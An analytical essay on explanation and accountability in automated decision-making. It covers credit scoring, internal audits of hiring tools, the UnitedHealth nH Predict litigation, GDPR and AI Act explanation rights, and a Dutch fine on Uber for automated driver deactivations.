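The last condition could defeat the purpose, because a refused applicant may need an explanation before she can suspect anything. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly allow for this by counting it as a reason for suspicion if the decision-maker has the power and the incentive to benefit itself at others' expense. Banks and agencies under pressure to cut spending often meet that description. A hospital usually does not, so a patient would need a more specific reason for doubt, such as a diagnosis that conflicts with her symptoms.

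### Do we expect more of machines than of people?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning, and the law does not always require an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an American judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. They recommend holding AI systems, for now, to a standard similar to that for people.

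One reply is that we can question and punish people. If a loan officer gives a poor reason for a refusal, her manager can ask follow-up questions, notice contradictions and dismiss her. Knowing this gives her a reason to decide carefully. A model has no job to lose, and even if a language model can answer questions, its answers may not reflect what influenced its decision. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, adds that automation removes the personal contact through which people can plead their own case. A model's prejudice also affects every applicant, not just those a single officer deals with. Taylor notes that the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard of transparency for machines than for people.

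In some ways, however, a machine is easier to examine than a person. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that it can reproduce a decision exactly and is not affected by social pressure. A bank can change an applicant's race in the data and run the model again, but it cannot make a loan officer forget the first interview and repeat it. To rerun a decision, the bank must have stored the inputs and the version of the model it used. It therefore seems reasonable to hold machines to a different standard, not simply a higher one. The organisation should make the model available for testing, and the people who chose it should answer questions and face the penalties.

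### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) distinguishes between how someone reached a conclusion and the reasons that support it. Philosophers call these the context of discovery and the context of justification. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to her decision. She doesn't have to provide a record of her brain activity, even though her mood or intuition may have influenced the ruling.

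Górski applies this to credit scoring. A statement that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal describes how the model reached its output, but gives no reason why age should count. The argument has three premises:

1. Explanation methods developed to meet the needs of AI developers.
2. Consumers need information they can use to understand a decision and protect their interests.
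3. The raw output of these methods does not give them this information, and neither does a notice that the bank used AI.

Górski concludes that a right to explanation should include a justification. As part of the argument, Górski describes research in which lawyers were shown texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced an AI classifier, and were unsure what to make of them. A bank that buys its scores from another company should still give its own reasons, just as a Polish court cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert witness decided the matter.

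The danger is that acceptable reasons are easy to invent. A bank could write that an applicant's income is too low for the repayments when the model had refused her because of her postcode. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications, with logical rules to support them, but acknowledges that these models can produce convincing falsehoods.

To reduce this danger, the bank should have to reverse the refusal if the applicant disproves the stated reason. Someone should also be able to check whether the bank approves other people with the same income, since such approvals would suggest that her income was not the real reason. A justification therefore does not have to describe the model's calculations, but checking whether it gives the real reason requires evidence of how the model behaves.

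The distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it matters a great deal for the welfare flag. It matters less for the diagnostic tool, because a doctor can often justify treatment by citing a biopsy and the results of clinical trials. Telling someone "The software gave you a high risk score" may accurately explain why an officer opened their file, but it does not justify demanding money from them.

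### Explanations, statistics and guarantees

The dispute over whether tested performance is enough is partly about which question needs an answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with statistical evidence about a system's overall performance and with formal guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system has some property.

| Tool | What it can answer | What it cannot settle |
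|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Did this factor affect this person's decision, and how? | How often the system makes mistakes, or whether it disadvantages a group in ways that appear only across many cases |
| Statistical evidence | How accurate or fair is the system overall? | Whether a particular decision was right |
| Formal guarantee | Does the system always have a property that someone has defined exactly? | Whether that property is the right one, or anything that nobody can define exactly |

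Statistical evidence suits the diagnostic tool because the hospital can say fairly precisely what counts as success. But some harm may have to occur before anyone can measure it, so a hospital should not rely on this evidence alone when a single failure would be catastrophic. Formal guarantees work well for encryption and lotteries, where people can define the requirement completely. A lender could prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score in its model, but not that the model treats applicants fairly in every sense they care about.

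The Australian debt system shows the limits of a guarantee. Even with a valid proof that the software divided annual income correctly, the debt notices would still have been wrong. Statistics could have shown that many people successfully disputed their notices, but a claimant could not see why her own notice was wrong until she knew that the system averaged her income.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider explanation most useful when nobody can fully specify a system's aims in advance or when its inputs may contain errors. In 2017 they were optimistic that the kinds of explanation the law demands from people would generally be technically feasible for such systems. Later work supports that optimism more strongly for direct tests of the model than for lists of the main factors.

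### Does an explanation make people more dependent?

Pamuk argues that counterfactual explanations can increase the state's power over people while appearing to help them. Suppose a child protection agency uses an algorithm to assess families and tells a mother that she could keep her child if she moved house or stopped drinking. This may be true, and it gives her a way to get what she wants. But she does not know why those changes matter or whether others would have worked, and with so much at stake she has little choice but to obey.

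When a model's details are published, most citizens cannot interpret them and must rely on experts, who often work for the companies that build such systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published much of the data behind its tool for screening reports of child abuse and neglect, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool increases racial disparities. Pamuk objects that the county never publicly defended the choices behind the design, such as which errors it was prepared to accept.

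Pamuk proposes that officials give the public a *system-level justification*, explaining why they adopted the system, what it aims to achieve, how it balances different kinds of error, and who gains or loses. The welfare agency in the earlier example would have to defend investigating 5.5 honest people for every fraudster it catches.

Pamuk's example of success is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades to British school leavers when the pandemic cancelled their exams in 2020. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. The public could then trace the unequal results to these choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.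 Pamuk notes that the algorithm had broken no law. However, the unequal results were visible in the grades, so it is hard to say how much the government's explanation contributed to the protests and resignations.

Pamuk's criticism of counterfactuals is strongest when the agency chooses which ones to disclose. The mother would depend much less on the agency if she could test what-if cases and had an independent adviser. System-level justifications also require experts, because someone has to check whether the officials' figures are true. Pamuk acknowledges that these justifications work only where the public is paying attention and can sanction officials. They also do little for a claimant whose pay record is wrong, since the agency could have excellent reasons for its system and still be mistaken about her.

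## What does accountability require of an organisation?

Accountability requires someone who can question officials about their system and act on the answers. Otherwise, officials can publish a justification, good or bad, without consequence. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) includes this requirement in defining accountability as a duty to answer to a forum. Bovens had public bodies in the European Union in mind, but each element of the definition also applies to a bank that has refused a loan.

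| Element | In a refused loan | What an explanation of the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The bank, and perhaps the company that built the model | Nothing |
| A forum | A court, a regulator or an ombudsman | Nothing |
| An obligation to answer | A statute, a contract or the regulator's powers | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification of conduct | Why the bank refused her, and why it chose this model, these inputs and this threshold | Part of the answer to the first question |
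| Questions | The forum can demand records and interview staff | Nothing, unless someone can also query the model |
| Judgement | The forum decides whether the bank acted properly | Some evidence |
| Consequences | Reversal, compensation, a fine or an order to stop using the model | Nothing |

Accountability requires the bank to answer for its conduct, which includes buying the model, setting the threshold and failing to check its address records. SHAP values describe a calculation, and no explanation method covers any of this.

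Bovens separates accountability from transparency, because an organisation can publish information that no particular forum ever examines. Accountability also requires that the organisation could face consequences, even if it never does. Otherwise it is only volunteering information. These consequences need not be fines. Bad publicity can be a consequence, and an ombudsman who cannot impose penalties may still be effective if a parliament acts on the findings.

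By this test, a letter to the refused applicant does not by itself make the bank accountable. She can ask questions, but she usually cannot make the bank answer them or penalise it for poor answers. She needs a court or regulator for that, and different forums want to know different things, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether the refusal was lawful, while a financial regulator may care more about whether the bank's lending is sound.

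Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, used Bovens's framework to review 242 articles on algorithmic accountability. According to Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) in *Computer Says No*, Wieringa concluded that several actors owe an account, which must cover the stages of the system's life. For the loan, developers would answer for the training data, managers for adopting the model, and staff for how they used it.

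*Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, found that accountability depended mainly on political forums paying attention beforehand. If they did not, it was very difficult for anyone else to correct problems later.

### How responsibility gets lost

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to holding anyone to account for harm involving computers. All four can arise when a bank automates its refusals.

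- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible for the result. Engineers choose the model, another company supplies the records, a committee sets the threshold and a loan officer sends the letter.
- **Bugs.** People treat faults in software as a fact of life. A bank might put a wrong refusal down to the error rate of any statistical model when the real cause was a data feed that nobody had checked.
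- **Blaming the computer.** Staff tell the applicant that the system refused her, as though the bank had played no part.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights of owners over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. A provider may keep its model as a trade secret and also exclude liability in the licence.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation liable, without having to work out who did what. It can hold the person at the top responsible and leave her to question her subordinates. It can judge each individual by their own contribution, which is fairest but requires detailed evidence. Or it can hold every member responsible for everything, which Bovens considers appropriate only in special cases, such as a small cabinet that decides jointly. For a refused loan, it seems best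 to start with the bank as a whole, because an applicant cannot find out which employee made the mistake.

Some philosophers think that in some cases nobody is responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, trace this idea of a "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued that if a machine keeps learning, people cannot predict or control it well enough to be responsible for what it does. Deborah Johnson disagreed, arguing that such gaps come from human decisions, not from the technology. Johnson's view seems right for a bank's credit model. The bank cannot foresee each mistake, but it can measure roughly how often the model is wrong, and it chose to use the model anyway.

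Blame for a failure often falls on the person nearest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors, although confusing instruments and the design of the automation had contributed. These case studies show how blame comes to be misplaced, but they cannot show how often this happens.

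The loan officer is in a similar position. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff often keep final responsibility for decisions made with software they had no say in adopting. Managers may also expect them to decide faster while checking suggestions they only partly understand. Adensamer and colleagues argue that a person can be responsible for using a system only if they have the skills and knowledge to question it. If the loan officer lacks these, naming her as the decision-maker leaves nobody who can answer for the refusal.

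### Do explanations draw blame away from the makers?

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can make this problem worse. Their argument has five steps:

1. We blame agents for acting on bad reasons.
2. A system that explains its decisions seems to have acted on reasons, and may also seem more intentional and more capable.
3. People will therefore blame the system more, which obscures the responsibility of its makers.
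4. An explanation also seems to give decision subjects control, so people may blame them too.
5. Makers can exploit both effects to escape responsibility.

The evidence they cite for the second and third steps is indirect. People blame algorithms that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges, they blame agents more for intentional acts, and they tend to trust explained systems too much. These findings make the argument plausible, but a direct test did not support it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran three studies with 1,153 participants in total and found that whether a system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users.

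The third step also assumes that people who blame the system more will blame its makers less, although they can blame both. An explanation might even direct attention to the bank, for example if it shows that the decision would have been different had the applicant been of another race. A language model that writes fluent reasons in the first person may seem more like an agent than a table of SHAP values does, so the result could differ for such models.

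The fourth step is more convincing. If a bank tells an applicant that she needed another £15,000 of income, the refusal looks like a fact about her finances, which hides the bank's choice of threshold. Lima and colleagues add that counterfactuals can give people a false sense of control, since many cannot change the trait in question.

A court can hold the bank liable regardless of whom the public blames. Lima and colleagues accept this, but worry that laws too far from public opinion would be unfamiliar to the people they govern and could slow the adoption of useful systems. They also accept that this conflict disappears if designers take responsibility for their systems. Their practical advice still holds even though the evidence about blame is weak. They recommend interpretable models where possible, explanations that do not present the algorithm as the agent, and records of who decided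 what throughout the system's life.

### What the organisation has to do and record

Lima and colleagues draw on reviewability, a proposal by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues. Under this proposal, an organisation should record relevant information when it commissions a system, builds the model and uses it, and when anyone investigates the results.

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant because it has wrongly recorded that she has lived at her address for two years, when she has lived there for 12. When she complains, someone has to find the decision, see what went into it, rerun the model with the right figure and change the outcome. Someone then has to find out where the wrong figure came from and whether the same fault affected other people. Each task depends on something the bank did beforehand.

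The bank needs a named person who is responsible for the model and has the authority to suspend it. It also needs to know who is responsible for the data, the threshold and complaints, because often no single department is responsible for a fault. Adensamer and colleagues developed guidelines and a digital tool, Vera, to help employers map these responsibilities before introducing a system and find where nobody has both the duty and the power to act.

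Before deployment, the bank should write down the model's purpose and justification, including what the model is meant to predict, which alternatives the bank considered, and which errors it is prepared to accept. If the bank writes this record only after a complaint, it can choose whatever reasons best fit the result.

Design records should state where the address data came from, what period it covers, how the bank tested the model and what changed between versions. The bank also needs to log each decision's inputs, model version, score and threshold, and any action by staff. If the bank sent an explanation, it should also keep the method, reference population and random seed, because SHAP can give a different main reason on a second run. Joshua Kroll, whose work on traceability Lima and colleagues discuss, also recommends structured logs and reproducible results.

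Human review is worth little unless the reviewer can overrule the model. She needs enough time, access to the applicant's own evidence, and assurance that disagreeing will not harm her career. Even then she may miss errors. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which an automated aid that had worked well began to give faulty advice, and every participant checked it less thoroughly than they should have.

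A low rate of overruling is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model is nearly always right or that reviewers approve whatever it suggests. The bank can find out which by adding test cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch only two out of 50, the review is not working.

When a complaint succeeds, the bank should correct the fault for everyone it affected. If the supplier that recorded the applicant's address wrongly did the same for 200 other people, most of them will never complain, because they do not know what the bank has on file. The bank has to find them itself, which it can do only if it kept its logs.

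Record-keeping has drawbacks. Detailed logs contain personal data that the bank must protect, and a frank memo about a model's weaknesses can become evidence against its author's employer. An organisation that is free to choose may therefore record very little, which is a good reason for the law to require records.

### An internal audit of a hiring tool

An organisation can produce many of these records through an internal audit. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, set out a five-stage audit procedure to follow before launching a system. They borrowed from industries such as aerospace, medical devices and finance, where engineers have to document possible failures in advance. A company could, for example, use the procedure to audit a tool it has built to rank applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs from their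 résumés.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the tool is for, compare this with the company's stated principles, and ask who could be harmed. This might include women who have taken career breaks or people who gained their experience in another country. This stage produces an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment.

**Mapping.** The auditors find out who built the tool, who will use it and how it fits into the company's work. Interviews are important because people's habits can change what a system does. If recruiters say they read only the top 20 résumés, a tool that officially only ranks applicants is in effect rejecting everyone else. The auditors produce a map of the people involved and a record of the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways the tool could fail and the consequences of each.

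During artifact collection, the auditors draw up a checklist of the documents they need and get them from the development team. These include a datasheet, which describes how the team gathered the training data, and a model card, which states the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. From these, the auditors might learn that the team trained the tool on the company's past hiring decisions and had no data on how well anyone did the job. The tool would then predict recruiters' choices rather than job performance. An incomplete checklist is also useful, since a missing datasheet suggests that nobody looked closely at the data.

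During testing, the auditors try to make the tool fail. They might take 200 résumés that reached the shortlist, add a one-year career break to each and run them again. If 50 drop off the shortlist, the failure is common, and it is also serious because people lose interviews. The auditors record the failure's likelihood and severity in an ethical risk analysis chart, which helps the company decide what to fix first.

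In the reflection stage, the auditors and the development team compare the results with what the company said it wanted at the start. They agree on how to reduce the risks, for example by retraining the tool on job performance or removing employment dates. The auditors also collect the documents from every stage in a design history file and write a summary report. Managers can then decide whether to launch, change or abandon the tool.

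Internal auditors can see code, training data and unfinished products, which outsiders rarely can, and they can act before anyone is harmed. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. In Bovens's terms, the auditors are a forum only if they can question the development team and their findings can have consequences. If the sales department can launch the tool whatever the report recommends, the audit is closer to advice.

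Rejected applicants are also unlikely to see any of these documents. The design history file would help them show that the company knew about the career-break problem, but only if a court, a regulator or an external auditor can obtain it.

### When another company holds the evidence

An organisation that buys its system may not have such a file. The applicant complains to the bank that refused her, but the provider holds the training data, design records and test results. The provider usually cannot see the bank's threshold, its complaints or how often its staff overrule the model, so neither has enough evidence to explain the whole decision.

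Accountability is harder when an automated decision depends on a longer chain of suppliers. An employer may buy a screening tool from a software company that built it on a third company's language model. If the third company replaces the model, the tool may rank the same résumés differently, and neither the employer nor the software company may know why. They may also be unable to reproduce last month's decisions because the old model is no longer available. Cobbe, Veale and Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), call the limit of what one party can see along such a chain that party's "accountability horizon".

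One solution is to hold the deployer answerable for the whole decision and let it recover its losses from the provider. The applicant then needs to deal with only one organisation, and the bank has a reason to ask for evidence before it signs the contract. It could require:

- the datasheet, the model card and the results of any audit
- notice of every change to the model, and access to old versions for as long as people can appeal
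- permission to test the model and to show the results to a regulator
- help with complaints within a fixed time.

A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large provider, and a contract between two companies gives the applicant no rights against the provider. These are reasons to place some duties directly on providers. The deployer can at least test the system on its own applicants, which requires no design records. A deployer that still cannot find out enough to answer an ordinary complaint should not let the system make that kind of decision.

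### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth is almost entirely about the company's conduct. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth refused to pay for some of their care in nursing facilities after serious illness or injury. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead case, which concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

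The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of physicians and threatened to fire employees who did not follow it. The court dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

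A post hoc explanation of nH Predict might show Lokken's family why the program predicted a short stay, but it would not settle these claims, because the court has to find out whether a physician made the decision.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators at its subsidiary naviHealth can approve care but not deny it. UnitedHealth says only physicians issue denials, and that they do so without relying on the prediction program nH Predict. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians do this work. The coordinators do use the program to plan discharges and to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. The program could therefore affect when a case reaches a physician, even if the physician never looks at the prediction.

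In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted some of the plaintiffs' requests for internal documents and refused others (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | The source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind it |
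| The names of its developers | |
| The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the names of its members | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Projected savings on this care, and documents on buying naviHealth to manage it | The group's overall value and profits |
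| Documents on government investigations into its use of AI for these claims | |

The court gave the plaintiffs evidence about the organisation but withheld the details of the model because the claims were for breach of contract. In a discrimination case, the data and rules might be essential. The order establishes only that the documents are relevant, not that UnitedHealth did anything wrong.

The staff records could matter most. Potter writes that, according to naviHealth documents reported by the news site STAT, the company's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If managers penalised coordinators for missing such a target, the coordinators had little freedom in practice to use clinical judgement. If coordinators faced no penalty for departing from the predictions, UnitedHealth's account becomes more credible.

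The published figures do not show how many denials were wrong. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which some people have called a 90% error rate. But Potter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. The reversal rate is still a reason to investigate the other 99,800 denials.

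The court's order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using the company and the program at the same time, either could have caused the increase.

Patients could appeal, but the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that came close to a final ruling so that none ever received one. The court had to assume this was true when deciding the motion, and it let the plaintiffs sue without finishing the four levels of appeal. If the allegation is correct, patients had an appeal procedure but no forum that could reach a lasting judgement. UnitedHealth also says in its own filing that patients receive a detailed explanation of why their cover is ending only if they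 appeal.

The supply-chain problem applies only partly to UnitedHealth. naviHealth was a separate company when it began this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019, but a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020, so UnitedHealth, the deployer, now controls the records of naviHealth, the provider. Other insurers use naviHealth's services without controlling it. Potter names Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit, as one of them.

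Getting the evidence has been slow. UnitedHealth had until 30 March 2026 to comply with the order, but Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that it got another month because of the volume of records. In August, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the two sides were still arguing over further documents and a new defence based on the premiums insurers file with the government. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected customers. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. By February 2026, three of the plaintiffs were the estates of patients who had died.

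## What does the law require organisations to explain?

The patients suing UnitedHealth had to rely on promises in their insurance documents to get records about nH Predict. In the European Union, a person can often demand an account of an automated decision without suing. The main basis for this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle personal data in the EU. But for years lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation.

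### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

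Recital 71, in the preamble to the GDPR, mentions a right to obtain an explanation, but Article 22 does not. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 normally require organisations to provide this information before they make a decision. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and colleagues concluded that it too covers only how the system works in general.

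Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed with the narrower reading of Article 15 of the GDPR, under which a bank could send everyone the same general description of its scoring. They pointed out that a person can request information under Article 15 after a decision, and argued that information is meaningful only if it helps her exercise her rights. On their reading, the bank has to tell a refused applicant something about her own refusal.

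### When a score counts as a decision

Before settling this question, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide who must provide the information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say what information it had used or how it had weighted each item, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

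This left her unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say that it made no decision and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU resolved this by ruling that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score already affects the person significantly.

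The ruling applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the court set no percentage threshold. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below its cut-off, while another reads the bank statements of such applicants and approves 40 of every 100. The score almost certainly counts as a decision at the first bank, but probably not at the second. A credit agency may not know how each customer uses its scores, so it would be wise to prepare for requests about every score.

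The ruling also affects whether the scoring is lawful, because a score that counts as a decision is prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applies. Michalsons reports that the case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allows SCHUFA's scoring.

### What the company has to explain

The dispute over the right to explanation reached the CJEU in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for information, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

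An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain the score. The company added nothing, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided it had done enough. CK went to a second court, whose expert listed what she should receive:

- the personal data the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
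- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, even if the calculation is complex. The ruling largely confirms Selbst and Powles's reading.

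The court did not adopt the expert's list. It ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank that sends an applicant pages of model documentation may therefore not have given the explanation the law requires.

The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation that is faithful to the calculation used, not a plausible account of another. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result it sent CK and the one that led to her refusal. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, although the court left the decision to the Austrian judges.

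The court also required that the person be able to understand which of her data the company used. An applicant cannot learn from one counterfactual about income whether the lender also considered her address. Bob's explanation to Alice left out the role of her gender, so it would probably fail this requirement.

The ruling gives people less help checking whether an explanation is true. CK can inspect her own data for errors, but the court did not say companies must give applicants enough information to reproduce the score. An applicant who suspects a false explanation may therefore have to rely on a data protection authority to investigate, since it can demand all the information it needs from the company.

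### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret entitled it to withhold further explanation. The CJEU ruled that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance.

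The company therefore no longer makes the final decision on its own claim to secrecy. The conflict may also arise less often than companies suggest, because they do not have to disclose a complex formula. A lender can usually say that a short residence counted against someone without giving its exact weight. But if the model is the simple rule "high income or long residence", any complete explanation would reveal all of it. The authority would then have to decide whether the applicant's interest in contesting the refusal outweighs the lender's interest in secrecy.

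### Two newer European rights

Two other EU laws give refused applicants a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions made with certain high-risk systems, including many used in credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
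|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with similar effects, that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The organisation that makes the decision, which can include a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
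| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied, and the significance and expected consequences | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| Other rights | Human intervention, giving a point of view and contesting the decision, under the contract and consent exceptions | None in this article | Giving a point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision |
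| Start date | May 2018 | Uncertain | 20 November 2026, through national laws |

If a loan officer reads a score, considers other evidence and makes a genuine decision, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions probably do not apply, but the other two laws still can. Those two laws also place the duty to explain on the organisation the applicant dealt with, even if it bought the score from another company.

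Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will matter most for partly automated decisions. Its wording is brief, and *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, which examines how courts and regulators have applied the GDPR, argues that the AI Act raises similar questions of interpretation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition of the right carries over to the AI Act. It also wants EU guidelines that link explanations to ways to obtain redress.

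### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

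The postponed rules include most of what an auditor would want from a provider. Article 11 requires technical documentation, Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, and Article 14 requires measures for human oversight. The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This could help a software company whose hiring tool depends on another company's language model.

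It is less clear whether the delay covers the right to explanation in Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes the delay as applying to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the right's start date as 2 August 2026. If the delay is limited to those sections, the right may already apply.

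A deployer could reply that the right concerns only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, in Chapter III, do not apply yet. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, a lender would be unwise to assume that it can ignore requests before December 2027.

Even then, older systems may be exempt from many of the duties. Cooley explains that providers can continue to supply a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline if its design does not change significantly. A bank could keep using an old credit model for years without the new documentation.

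In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would make such decisions easier to justify, but would not by itself remove the right to an explanation.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. The French data protection authority's *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) traces the case to 2020, when a human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

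The decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber temporarily suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. The authority says the software could also permanently remove drivers for low customer ratings.

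The authority found that no human took part in these decisions, and that they significantly affected drivers because a driver without an account cannot earn money on the platform. It also found that Uber had not properly informed the drivers.

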